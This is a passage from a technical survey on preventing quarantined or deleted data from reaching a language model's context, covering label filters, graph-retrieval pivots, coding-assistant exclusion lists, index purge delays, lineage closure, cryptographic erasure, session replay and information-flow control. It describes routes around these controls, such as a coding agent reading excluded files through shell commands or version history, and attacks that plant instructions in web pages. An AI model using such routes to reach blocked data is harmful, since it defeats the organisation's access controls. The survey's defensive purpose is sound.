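All four filter positions depend on correct labels. Citing work by Thornton, *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that defences for search systems that combine vectors with a graph remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels are randomly corrupted.

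In the bank-details example, suppose each of the 18 forged pages independently has a 5% chance of being wrongly labelled as permitted. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. If the chance per page is 10%, this rises to 85%. Failing closed doesn't catch these errors, because it only blocks items whose labels are missing. To find them, an inspector has to compare the labels on a random sample of items with the original decisions. The sample should include items labelled as permitted, because the dangerous errors are quarantined items with that label.

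*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can avoid the problem by judging permissions from the text. The test used the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which each class of character may use only certain spells. It included 603 stored spell descriptions and 389 requests, 261 of which a correct system should refuse. ARBITER uses a language model to judge each request against a description of the user's role, and then to judge the answer. The paper compared it with a static filter that checked the role against the tags on each spell.

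With the best of four models, ARBITER classified 85% of requests correctly, and the static filter 91%. The published precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through roughly 23 of the 261 forbidden requests and the static filter roughly 5. ARBITER wrongly refused roughly 35 of the 128 permitted requests, and the static filter roughly 32.

These scores measure whether the user got an answer, not whether a forbidden document entered the context. Some of the static filter's errors arose because the model had learned about the game in training and answered without the document, and others because the search discarded relevant documents with similarity scores below 0.5. Neither kind of error means that a forbidden document got past the filter.

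ARBITER's score, however, can be high even when forbidden text has reached the model's context. Its first check, used alone with the best model, caught only 60% of the forbidden requests, so about 104 would have gone on to the search. ARBITER adds the user's role to the search text, which favours suitable documents but doesn't exclude the others. The check on the answer helped raise the share caught to 91%, but it runs after the model has read whatever the search returned. Lorenzo and colleagues don't report how many contexts contained forbidden spells.

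Learned filters can also depend on how the user phrases a question. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites an enterprise confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74.35% when users omitted the project's name. A learned filter may help find mislabelled documents, but these results don't justify letting it override a "quarantined" label.

### Routes that skip the filter

A filter on the main search screens only the results of that search. Some systems also store a graph of facts and use the search results as starting points in it. In the pipelines that *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) examines, the retrieved chunks determine which previously extracted facts the software adds to the model's evidence. Suppose Bob is allowed to read an email that mentions Project Falcon, and the graph links Falcon to a quarantined memo about a merger. The search correctly returns the email, the software follows the link,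 and facts from the memo enter the context.

Thornton examines this route in *Retrieval Pivot* (2026). *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies that paper mainly as a defence, with a secondary contribution on extracting private knowledge. The software has to check permission at every step through the graph, for links as well as items. For example, permitted documents may mention both Falcon and the company it plans to buy, while the link "Falcon will acquire" comes only from the memo. The tester should place quarantined items one link and two links away from a permitted passage, because a filter that checks only immediate neighbours will pass the first test and fail the second.

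Some systems retrieve a short passage and then add the surrounding text, or the whole document, to give the model more information. If the company has quarantined only one clause of a contract, retrieving a permitted clause next to it can also put the quarantined clause into the model's context.

Some systems run a word search and a vector search side by side and merge the results. A programmer may add the quarantine filter to one and forget the other. To check both, the tester needs a question that only the word search can answer, such as one about a rare part number, and a question that describes the quarantined document without using any of its words.

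An assistant can fetch a document without searching if it has the document's identifier, perhaps from a link in an old email or a citation in an earlier answer. A tester can request each quarantined item by its identifier from an account that isn't allowed to see it, and repeat the request through every tool the assistant can use.

Assistants that write their own database queries need a check before each query runs. If an employee asks how many orders a customer has open, the database returns only a number, and a later filter can't use that number to detect whether forbidden rows contributed to it. *Beyond Document Retrieval* describes a test of 21 questions from users in four roles, with two invented data sources. An assistant that ran each query directly violated the access policy seven times. A version that first checked the policy and validated the query had no violations, and both were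 equally accurate on the questions they answered. Both versions received the same ready-made interpretation of each question, so the test didn't show whether the policy check would still work if the assistant misunderstood a question. The test was also small. A design that violated the policy in 13% of cases would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 21 questions without a violation.

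Quarantined data can reach the context by many routes, so a second check just before the model call is useful even where the search already filters correctly. This check can cover every route at once if each piece of the context still carries the identifiers of its sources.

### Coding assistants and exclusion lists

A programmer who uses a coding assistant may want to keep passwords, customer data or a licensed library away from the model. Exclusion lists are meant to do this by naming files or folders that the assistant must ignore. GitLab's *Duo Context Exclusion* specifies such a list for Duo, its coding assistant. An administrator can exclude a folder, a single file or every file with a certain extension, and can make exceptions, such as allowing two files in an excluded folder. The specification strictly requires that Duo send no content from excluded files to a language model or an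 embedding model.

The specification lists 19 features that must follow the rule. Some are obvious, such as a chat command that includes a file. Others use files the programmer never selected. Duo's code suggestions can draw on other open tabs and imported files, so an excluded file open in one tab must not influence suggestions in another. The list also covers code reviews, summaries of proposed changes, and search across the whole codebase. A tester can make a table with one row per feature and try each feature on an excluded file, a file exempted from exclusion, and a newly excluded file.

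GitLab acknowledges that a user can paste the contents of an excluded file into the chat, a gap that software can't reasonably close. A rule based on paths also fails if someone copies the file to a folder that isn't on the exclusion list, because the assistant can then read the copy. An inspector can look for such copies by comparing the contents of excluded files with those of all other files.

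Coding assistants that run commands are harder to restrict. The assistant's file-reading tool may block an excluded file, but a shell command can still search every file in the project for a word and print the matching lines. The assistant could also print an old version of the file from the project's history, or run a test that writes a password to the screen. In each case the text enters the next context as tool output. GitLab's specification covers Duo Workflow, the agent feature of its assistant, but doesn't describe how to apply the exclusion list to shell commands.

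Checking the text of each command is a weak defence, because many different commands can read the same file. It is more reliable to leave the file out of the environment where the commands run, or to run them under an account that has no permission to open it. The tester should then ask the assistant to obtain the file by several means, including a search, the version history and a small program that opens it. The test passes only if the operating system denies access, since an assistant that refuses one request might comply with the next.

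The specification also determines what the user learns about an exclusion. A code review that skips excluded files would list their names in a message, which would be a mistake if the names themselves are confidential.

### The delay between a new rule and a clean index

Excluding a file doesn't remove it from an index that already contains it. GitLab's specification aims to delete the stored content within 30 minutes of a change to the exclusion list, but classes this deletion as "nice to have" for the first version. The ban on sending excluded content to a model is mandatory. If the codebase search doesn't check the current list when someone asks a question, GitLab can't enforce that ban without also deleting the stored content.

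Delays can range from milliseconds to hours. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and its vector when the two were in separate tables, and no delay when a single transaction updated both. Their tables were in the same database, so an outside search service would probably take longer. At one search per second, an assistant would run 1,800 searches in the 30 minutes GitLab aims for and 14,400 in the four hours Copilot may need, and any of them could return the file.

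A tester can measure the delay by quarantining a test file at a known time, then repeating a question that matches it every few seconds until the file no longer appears. The test needs several runs, including some under heavy load, because the longest delay matters more than the average. It should also measure how long a cleared file takes to reappear, since a wait of hours will tempt people to work around the quarantine.

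The better design checks each result against the current quarantine rule when the search runs, regardless of its label in the index. Purging still reduces the number of remaining copies, but keeping quarantined text out of the context no longer depends on how quickly purging finishes. The check identifies stored text only by its link to the original file, so it can miss summaries and cached answers that have lost that link.

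## Finding the copies that quarantined data leaves behind

When an organisation quarantines a file or deletes a message, other parts of the system may already hold text made from it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, both containing the code. A week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. If Alice deletes her message, the code remains in all three texts, and perhaps in the search index and last night's backup.

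To measure how common this is, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 invented secrets in long two-person conversations, each in a single turn, and had a small open model write memories of the conversations. The model produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns. These mentioned the topics of 22 secrets and contained 14 of the secrets word for word, so a search for the exact secrets would have missed eight. A larger model copied 60 of 71 secrets word for word.

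### An inventory of stored copies

An inspector can list the copies by following one test message through the software and noting every place where the software writes something. Searching the raw files for the message then reveals places the inspector missed in the code. For each copy, the inspector needs to know which step could bring it back into a context.

| Copy | Can it re-enter a context? | By what step |
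|---|---|---|
| Chunk | Yes | Search returns it, or the software adds it as the surroundings of another chunk |
| Embedding | Only through the text it points to | Search matches the vector and the software fetches the text |
| Extracted fact | Yes | Memory search, or a user profile that the software adds to every prompt |
| Session summary | Yes | Memory search, or compaction, where the summary replaces the conversation |
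| Summary of summaries | Yes | The same steps, and as material for the next summary |
| Learned procedure | Yes | The assistant loads it to repeat a task |
| Cached answer | Yes | The application returns it, then sends it to the model as part of the conversation |
| History table | If some feature reads it | An undo function or a database tool |
| Soft-deleted vector | If it becomes active again and its text still exists | Someone restores it, or a rebuild of the index ignores the deletion mark |
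| Free database page | Not through ordinary queries | File recovery, or a tool that reads the raw file |
| Log | If some feature reads it | A log-search tool, or an index that includes logs |
| Backup | After a restore | The restored database feeds searches again |

Learned procedures are on the list because an assistant can save the steps of a successful task, including any details it used. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an assistant may replay such a procedure where it no longer fits.

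Deleting data can create another copy of it in a history table. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source library that gives assistants long-term memory. Version 2.2.1 keeps a second database with raw messages and each memory's history, and when a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into that history. In a test with six messages, the researchers searched mem0 for each topic they wanted it to forget and deleted every match. Afterwards, no live memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. In a test with 60 messages, six secrets remained in the history database.

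These leftovers don't prove that the model would have read the secrets, because memory search returns live memories. They become dangerous if the assistant can query the history database or if a feature restores old versions. Recent messages can reach a model more directly, because mem0 shows its last ten messages to the model that extracts facts. If a message is still among those ten when the user deletes the memory made from it, the model may extract the same fact again.

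Some vector indexes delete a vector by marking it as deleted but leave it in the file. Ameur and colleagues reversed these marks and used the recovered vectors to pick the true sentence out of 100 candidates for 26 of 35 secrets. An embedding can reveal the text to someone who steals the file, although it doesn't by itself put readable text into a language model's context.

Restoring a backup brings back the quarantined data. If the quarantine list was in the same database, the restore also replaces the current list with an older one that may not include that data. The organisation should therefore store the list elsewhere and apply it before the restored system handles any requests.

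### Cached answers and cached computation

Some applications store finished answers and reuse them when someone asks the same question or a similar one. Suppose an assistant answers a question about supplier prices on Monday, and the company quarantines the price list on Tuesday. On Wednesday another employee asks the same question and gets Monday's answer. She has now read quarantined content, but a log of model calls has no record of it because the application didn't call the model. If she asks a follow-up question, the application sends the conversation to the model, including the cached answer, and the quarantined content enters the model's context.

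To avoid returning cached answers that contain quarantined data, the application can store the identifiers of the sources with each answer and apply the exclusion rule before returning it. The check also has to confirm that the current user may see those sources, because the assistant may have first answered the question for someone else. Emptying the whole cache after every new quarantine discards usable answers too, but it works even without a record of which sources each answer used.

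A prefix cache stores computation instead of answers, and it adds no new text to the context. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token, which the serving software can keep in a KV cache. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, explain that the software reuses these numbers only for prompts that begin with exactly the same bytes. If an old prompt contained instructions followed by the price list, a new prompt without the list can reuse only the numbers for the instructions. A prompt that matches any further must itself contain text from the list, so the exposure would have occurred without the cache.

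This reasoning fails if software edits the cache of a running session instead of recomputing it. Yao and colleagues removed only the cached numbers for the unwanted text. The assistant still leaked that text in 13%, 63% and 93% of episodes in three test suites, because the model had computed the cached numbers for later tokens partly from it. Those later tokens could also include the assistant's own answers and summaries.

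### Lineage closure on six items

Lineage closure means finding every descendant of a quarantined source, retiring it, rebuilding it from permitted sources where possible, and checking the result. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a procedure of this kind for assistants' memories:

1. Start from the quarantined source and follow the recorded links to everything made from it, then to everything made from those items, until no new items appear.
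2. Block all of them before repairing any.
3. Rebuild the items that still have enough permitted sources, starting with those nearest the sources. The others stay blocked.
4. Validate each rebuilt item before returning it to use, and only if every rebuilt item it depends on has passed too.

The second step matters because repairs take time. When Zhao and colleagues skipped it, the repair took about half as long, but all the affected items remained available until it finished. The rebuild must also start from permitted sources. If the software instead asks a model to remove the forged prices from an old summary, the summary enters that model's context, which breaks a rule that covers every model call.

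For example, a price list, A, gives a forged price of €37.50 per unit, and a genuine email, B, says the company will order 2,000 units for a launch. The assistant has made four other items from them. The software failed to record one link, from A to D.

| Item | Actual sources | Recorded sources | Result of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: price list | None | None | In quarantine |
| B: email about the order | None | None | Stays in use |
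| C: Monday's summary | A and B | A and B | Rebuilt from B |
| D: fact, "The launch order will cost €75,000" | A and B | B only | Survives |
| E: weekly summary | C | C | Rebuilt from the new C |
| F: cached answer, "Set aside €75,000" | D | D | Survives |

Starting from A, the software finds C and then E. It blocks both, then writes a new C from the email and a new E from the new C. It never reaches D or F, so the forged price still determines the budget. A text search for "37.50" wouldn't find D or F either. If the missing link had been the one from D to F, only F would have remained.

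Failing closed would have caught D if D had no recorded sources, but it lists a genuine one. An inspector could find the error by comparing D's listed sources with a record of the context in which the model wrote it. The final check should also repeat the search for descendants, because a session that read the old summary before the block may have written something new since. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) call the retiring and rebuilding "recorded-lineage closure" in *AfterDeleteBench* and stress that their good results with it depend on complete records.

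A small share of missing links in the lineage records can leave a much larger share of affected items in use. Zhao and colleagues measured this by deleting links at random. With 0.5% of the links missing, 8.6% of the affected items stayed in use after the repair. The share rose to 17.7% with 1% missing, 34.2% with 2% and 61.8% with 5%. These figures are close to what we would expect if each item could be reached only through a chain of about 19 links. With 1% of links missing, for example, the chance that such a chain is broken is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or 17.4%.

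With complete records, none of the affected items stayed in use, but that follows from the design, which blocks everything it finds. The more informative result is that six existing memory systems, including mem0, left 70% to 90% of the affected items available after a deletion when using their normal update and search functions.

Rebuilding recovered fairly little after deletions. The procedure restored 22.4% of the repair candidates to use in one test suite and 5.1% in the other, and attempting every repair would have raised these rates only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. Checking only the format of rebuilt items isn't enough, since that check passed 88.6% of bad rebuilds. A test of task performance alone passed 29.8%, and the combined checks passed none.

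A lineage record needs the version of each source as well as its name. If version 3 of a manual is poisoned and version 4 is clean, a record that lists only "manual" doesn't show whether a summary of it is safe. *MemShift* (2026) examines three formats for moving memories between assistants and finds that only one can record the version of a source document. The version field in that format is optional, and the format has no rule for invalidating a memory when its source changes.

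Rebuilding also requires that the permitted sources still exist. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping an unalterable record of the original material and a separate store of derived items, so that software can rebuild the store from the record. This makes closure easier, but the record also preserves the quarantined text, so every rebuild has to apply the exclusion rule.

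Some systems use dependencies only to reorder results. In an example from *PACMI* (2026), an assistant learns that a hotel it planned to recommend is sold out. The software follows the links from the old information to the recommendation, then puts the new evidence and still-valid memories first. This helps with outdated facts but doesn't quarantine them, because a low-ranked item can still enter the context when there is room.

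### Making copies unreadable without finding them

Ameur and colleagues' erasure method, Linera, encrypts every memory with a key that depends on the keys of the items it came from:

- for an original message, k = F(S, t)
- for a derived memory, k = H(k₁, …, kₘ, F(S, t))

S is a secret master key, t is the item's public tag, and F turns the two into a value that looks random. The keys k₁ to kₘ belong to the sources of the derived memory, and H combines them with F's output into one key.

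To forget Alice's message, the software replaces S with a "punctured" version that works for every tag except the message's. Nobody can then compute the message's key. The keys of the summary and the fact depend on that key, and the key of the profile entry depends on the summary's, so all four texts become unreadable at once. The software doesn't have to locate them, so the method also covers encrypted backups that nobody can rewrite. But it only works if no copy of the old S survives.

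The method still needs to know the sources of each memory. Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of recording them. Their "sound" rule lists everything that was in the model's context when it wrote the memory. Their "attributed" rule lists only the three items in that context whose embeddings are closest to the memory's.

They then asked each system to forget the 35 turns with secrets, took all its files and current keys, and looked for the secrets. The three comparison methods erase only the original turns. Two of them encrypt the memories, with either one key per item or one key per period, called an epoch.

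| Method | Items erased | Secrets found by any route | Exact secret in readable memories | Topic in a derived memory | Identified from vectors | Exact secret in raw files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 35 |
| One key per item, or one per epoch (same results) | 35 | 22 | 14 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 56 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Linera, sound rule | 526 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

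The readable memories matter most for leakage into a context because the assistant could retrieve them in its next search. Encryption without lineage cleaned up the raw files but left as many exact secrets in readable memories as ordinary deletion did. The attributed rule missed three secrets because it did not list the original turn as a source. In the run with the larger model and 71 secrets, ordinary deletion leaked 70, separate keys leaked 67, Linera with the attributed rule leaked 13, and Linera with the sound rule leaked none.

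The sound rule erases many memories that don't contain the quarantined data. The 526 items in the table include about half of the 967 derived memories. Because the model read earlier summaries when it wrote new ones, the average memory traced back to 167 turns. If a user asks the system to forget a random share p of all turns, a memory made from f turns survives with a probability of about (1 − p)ᶠ. For p = 1%, that is 96% for a memory made from four turns and 19% for one made from 167. Memories vary in how many turns they draw on, and the measured loss at 1% was 74.8%.

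Writing memories from smaller pieces of conversation greatly reduces how many are lost when turns are forgotten. When the larger model wrote from windows of four turns without reading earlier memories, forgetting 1% of turns erased 3.8% of derived memories, compared with 73.0% for whole sessions. The window-based memory also gave better answers, scoring 31.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer before forgetting and 30.7 after, while the session-based memory scored 27.8 and 13.8. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving turns brought the window-based score back to 31.8 and the session-based score to 27.9. For the session-based memory, this meant reprocessing 169 sessions, which took 19 minutes.

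With Linera added, an attacker found no secrets in either mem0 test, but only one of 11 memories survived in the short test and three of 130 in the long one. So few survived because the model that extracts mem0's memories receives the last ten messages.

Linera doesn't remove a secret that Alice repeated in another message, that someone copied out of the system earlier, or that the model learned in training. It also misses sources if a tool reads memory without going through the software that records sources. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and stronger models may copy secrets more or less often. Puncturing the key can't be undone, so the method suits deletion requests better than a quarantine that the organisation may lift if an investigation clears the file.

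### Tracking the messages behind each answer

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) proposes DeLLM, a system that also treats everything in the context as a source but finds and removes the descendants without encryption. DeLLM can mark messages as unavailable instead of destroying them, which would suit a temporary quarantine.

In Ohrimenko's example, a user says in message 1 that she lives in Paris. The model acknowledges this in message 2, and its answers in messages 4 and 8 reveal the city indirectly. Deleting only messages 1 and 2 would leave those clues. DeLLM has recorded that message 1 was in the context for messages 2, 4 and 8, so it removes messages 1, 2, 4 and 8 and keeps messages 3, 5, 6 and 7.

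This works only if most messages stay out of most contexts. Many chat applications include the latest exchange in every new context, which links each answer to the one before it. Deleting one message would then require deleting everything after it. DeLLM instead retrieves up to five earlier messages that resemble the question.

One test of DeLLM used 100 invented people, each with ten personal facts. With DeLLM, the model gpt-4.1-nano correctly answered every question about the facts to be forgotten before deletion and 2.5% afterwards. It still answered every question about the other facts. With an ordinary memory, the same model still answered 96% of the questions about the facts the user had asked it to forget. Without memory, it got 1% right by guessing. In a second test, on fictional authors, DeLLM's accuracy on deleted facts fell from 95% to 27.5%, below the 32.5% the model achieved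 without memory.

With an ordinary memory, gpt-5-nano's recall of the deleted facts rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests that the deletion requests repeated the facts and placed them closer to the questions. The inventory should therefore include deletion requests, which DeLLM leaves out of its history by default.

Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message similar enough to the request, without using lineage. On 20 of the invented people, a loose similarity threshold left 9% of the deleted facts answerable and reduced accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. A threshold loose enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate reduced that accuracy to 25.8%.

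The smaller contexts lowered accuracy on questions about long conversations between people, where DeLLM scored 79% with gpt-4.1-nano, compared with 84% when the model received the whole conversation. On questions about the fictional authors, DeLLM scored 89%, compared with 68% when the model received the full history.

DeLLM records no link between two messages from the user, so deleting "I live in Paris" leaves a message in which she says she usually runs beside the Seine. The tests used requests that named the exact message to delete, which are easier to handle than vague ones. Ohrimenko proposes treating summaries as derived messages and rebuilding them, but the experiments don't test this or cover tools.

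### Replaying a session without the quarantined item

Cleaning the stored memories doesn't help a session that is already running, because its conversation, summaries and plans may contain the item. Restarting the session would remove any copies but lose all its work. Yao and colleagues' software instead finds where the item entered, restores the last checkpoint before that point, removes the item from the recorded inputs and has the model process the remaining inputs again. If a session has T steps and the item entered at step τ, the replay takes T − τ + 1 steps, so an item that entered at step 31 of 40 requires a replay of 10 steps.

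Yao and colleagues compared replay with simpler remedies in 280 test episodes. After they deleted the stored memory record, the assistant still revealed the item in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the test suite, exactly as often as without the deletion. Telling the assistant to forget the item seemed to help when the researchers asked one ordinary question, but in a smaller test with six probing questions, the assistant revealed it every time. Removing the item and everything derived from it stopped the leaks, but the assistant then acted differently from one that had never seen the item. Replay also stopped the leaks, and it reproduced the behaviour of a full restart.

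Replay required recomputing 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. An ordinary prefix cache achieves much of that reduction, lowering the number for a restart to 202. Replay's remaining advantage depends on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the item. In the main tests, half of the later steps were unrelated by design. When none were unrelated, replay gave no further reduction over the prefix cache.

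Another of their tests shows why searching for text isn't enough. A user tells the assistant to avoid a certain provider and later withdraws the preference. The assistant then chooses between that provider and a nearly equivalent one. An assistant that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time. The rate was 100% after deleting the memory record, and 80% after removing the original message but not the notes made from it. The assistant never stated the withdrawn reason in these cases. After replay, the rate was back to 32%.

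Exact replay requires that the model's randomness be fixed and that its tools return the same results from a saved state. It can't recall an email the assistant has already sent. It also keeps the user's later messages unchanged, even those she wrote in response to the quarantined item. If the assistant quoted the forged price and she replied, "Yes, order 2,000 at €37.50", her reply brings the price back into the context unless the software also removes it from her message.

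## Carrying labels through text that a model writes

When a model summarises three documents, nothing in the summary marks which words came from which document. Ordinary software can copy a file and its label together, but a model reads its whole context as one stream of tokens, and any part of it may affect any word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls it an unsolved research challenge to separate information from different sources as it flows through a model.

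*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example of the resulting leak. An employee asks an assistant to read an overview written for partners and a confidential quarterly report, then asks it to email a combined summary to an outside partner. Only the email breaks the company's rule. The model's context contains both texts but not their labels, so the model can't detect that the combination is forbidden. Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 requests that broke a hidden rule of this or a similar kind, and each model carried out between 54 and 59 of them. A filter that scanned the content classified 69% of all cases correctly. A program outside the model that had access to the labels and recorded what was read in the session classified 93% correctly.

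### Labels that can be combined

Information-flow control is a method from computer security for tracking such mixtures. Every piece of data carries a label, labels are ordered from less to more restrictive, and a fixed rule gives the label of anything made from several pieces. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to assistants that use tools. In its notation, ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. The join, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

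For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read the data. A smaller set is more restrictive, so the join is the intersection:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Only B and C may read a text made from both sources. For integrity, which concerns how far to trust the data, the simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". Any mixture that includes untrusted data is untrusted. A full label pairs the permitted readers with an integrity label, and the rule combines each part separately.

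The method works with any labels that have such an order and join. An organisation could therefore add a third part with the values "current" and "quarantined", and treat anything made partly from quarantined data as quarantined.

### FIDES and the label of a conversation

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a planner, which is the software that decides when to call the model and when to run a tool. In the basic form of their design, the planner keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it with every message:

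ℓ(context) ← ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(message)

Any text the model writes gets the labels of everything the model has read. Like the "sound" rule of Ameur and colleagues, this often labels text as more restricted than it is, but it can't miss a source that was in the context.

Suppose an assistant's owner asks it to summarise what the company knows about a delivery, and the assistant calls three tools.

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
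|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | Everyone; trusted | Everyone; trusted |
| Result 1: group chat with the delivery date | Owner, Alice, Bob; trusted | Owner, Alice, Bob; trusted |
| Result 2: contract with the price | Owner, Alice, Carol; trusted | Owner, Alice; trusted |
| Result 3: supplier's public web page | Everyone; untrusted | Owner, Alice; untrusted |
| The model's summary | Owner, Alice; untrusted | Owner, Alice; untrusted |

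The summary gets this label even if it contains only the delivery date, which Bob already knows. If the assistant tries to email the summary to Bob, the planner blocks the email because Bob isn't among the readers. It also blocks a payment to the supplier, because actions with serious consequences require a trusted context and the web page might contain an attacker's instructions.

These checks prevent tools from sending quarantined text on, but the model can still read it. By default, the planner treats calls to the model as harmless and applies the policy only before tool calls. Costa and colleagues note that the policy can instead be checked before each of the planner's actions, including calls to the model. A rule that keeps quarantined text out of the context requires this broader check.

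A check can also come too late when one tool both reads and sends data. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in the same call. Before the call, the context contains nothing secret, so a check of its current label allows the email. APPA, their control system for assistants, first adds the label the tool is expected to contribute and checks the result. It then checks the data the tool returned before adding it to the context.

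FIDES's guarantee covers data that flows into a tool's arguments or results. Someone who can see which tools the assistant calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the secret data that guided those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the assistant has read anything secret.

A stored label can also go out of date. If someone quarantines the contract on Tuesday, the label on Monday's summary doesn't change. The summary therefore needs a list of its sources as well as a label, so that lineage closure can find it.

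### Four treatments of a derived item

FIDES labels each piece of text during a session. Liu covers saving labelled text for later, and allows four ways to handle it. Suppose the assistant is about to save a digest of two private notes: Alice's, whose audience is {owner, Alice}, and Bob's, whose audience is {owner, Bob}.

| Treatment | Result for the digest | When Liu's design uses it |
|---|---|---|
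| Split by audience | Two notes, one for {owner, Alice} and one for {owner, Bob} | The sources can stay separate |
| Intersect the audiences | One digest for {owner} | The text can't be divided |
| Grant explicitly | The owner also lets one exact group, such as {owner, Alice, Bob}, see this digest | Someone with authority makes an authenticated decision about this item |
| Suppress | No digest, or one that stays in quarantine | The record of sources is incomplete, or a source was available only through a grant |

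Splitting is safe only if the model writes each note in a separate call that contains only that audience's sources. If it writes both notes from the same context, Bob's information may end up in the note for Alice.

The rule in the last row prevents a temporary permission from becoming permanent. Suppose the owner grants Bob access to Alice's note, the assistant writes a summary of it, and the owner then withdraws the grant. If the summary had inherited the grant, Bob could still read it. Liu therefore computes the audience of a derived item from the original audiences of its sources and ignores their grants.

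Liu compared intersection with a policy of suppressing every derived item. The items remained available in all eight matched cases under intersection and in none under suppression. Suppression removes every derived item by design, so the test mainly confirms that intersection doesn't also remove them. It doesn't measure how often the remaining audience is large enough to be useful. In the example above, intersection leaves a digest that only the owner can use.

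### When everything ends up restricted

Joins can only tighten a label, so a long session tends towards a context that almost nobody may see and no tool may act on. Suppose a colleague has a 90% chance of being allowed to read each document that an assistant uses, independently of the others. After 20 documents, the chance that she may read a summary of them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can never remove such a block.

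Label checks can prevent an assistant from completing many legitimate tasks. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) tested an assistant with and without the checks on AgentDojo, a common benchmark of office tasks and attacks. The checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% in a version with several linked requests. With the checks, almost no attacks succeeded. Most of the loss in completed tasks came from integrity labels, because legitimate tasks often depend on outside data, such as the amount on an invoice. A system that only restricts who can read the data might lose less.

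**Hiding data behind variables.** Like Willison's design, the full version of FIDES can show the model a variable's name in place of a tool result, but only when the result would tighten the context's label. If the user asks the assistant to forward three emails, the model can request a message whose content is "#read_emails_0", and the software fills in the text. FIDES does this field by field, so the model can still see the harmless parts of a result.

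Sometimes the model needs information about the hidden text before it can continue. FIDES can then ask a quarantined model, of the kind Willison proposed, and require the answer to fit a fixed form, such as yes or no. The label also records this form, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer because it carries at most one bit. However, the quarantined model still reads the text, which breaks a rule that keeps quarantined data out of every model call. Repeated questions can also leak more than one bit, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

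Costa and colleagues report that, with the policy enforced, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than the basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. SPA also keeps results hidden across requests. It stores each result with its label, and when the user makes a new request, the planning model receives only descriptions of the stored results. With label checks on, when a later request needed an available result, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time. Anyone inspecting such a system should also read the descriptions, because a title like "Offer to buy Falcon Ltd" reveals the secret by itself.

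**Reading in a disposable branch.** APPA can copy the conversation into a temporary branch, let the model read the restricted data there, and then discard the branch. Only values of a fixed form, such as a ticket number and a severity level, return to the main conversation. The branch has to start with the main conversation's label, because otherwise secrets already in the conversation could return with a public label. As with variables, a model still reads the data, but the main context stays clean.

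Kravchenko and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 simulated office tasks, on which APPA completed 88% of runs with one model. It completed 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without its suggestions for resolving a blocked action. No attack succeeded against any of these versions. Two FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. This isn't a fair ranking of the two designs, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies, which left out several of the restrictions that the benchmark tests.

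Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced an answer and then has the model regenerate the answer from those messages alone. If only the group chat influenced the delivery summary, the new version would get the more permissive label {owner, Alice, Bob}, trusted, because the second call didn't contain the contract or the web page. The first call did contain them, so the method can keep their content out of what the software stores but can't undo the model's exposure to it.

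**Partial labels.** Many tools return data without labels. Treating all of it as public is dangerous, but treating all of it as secret blocks too much work. APPA records the known part of the context's label and lists the sources whose labels are unknown. Work continues until an action, such as emailing an outsider, depends on the missing information. APPA then runs a "cast", a procedure that assigns a label within a limit an administrator set in advance. If no cast applies, APPA blocks the action. The model has read the unlabelled text by the time a cast runs, so an organisation that wants to keep quarantined data out of the context would have to resolve the label before admitting the text.

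### NeuroTaint: searching for what the model used

A context label records everything the model could have used. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that tries to establish what the model did use. It searches the log of a finished session for a connection between a source, such as an email, and a sink, which is a tool call with consequences, such as writing a report.

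The source's content may appear in the sink, perhaps as a paraphrase. The source may also influence a decision without appearing in the result, as when a forged "policy update" makes an assistant forward a customer's message to an attacker. A third kind of connection spans several sessions, as in a test case where an assistant stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and uses it in a report on day 4.

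NeuroTaint searches for these connections in stages:

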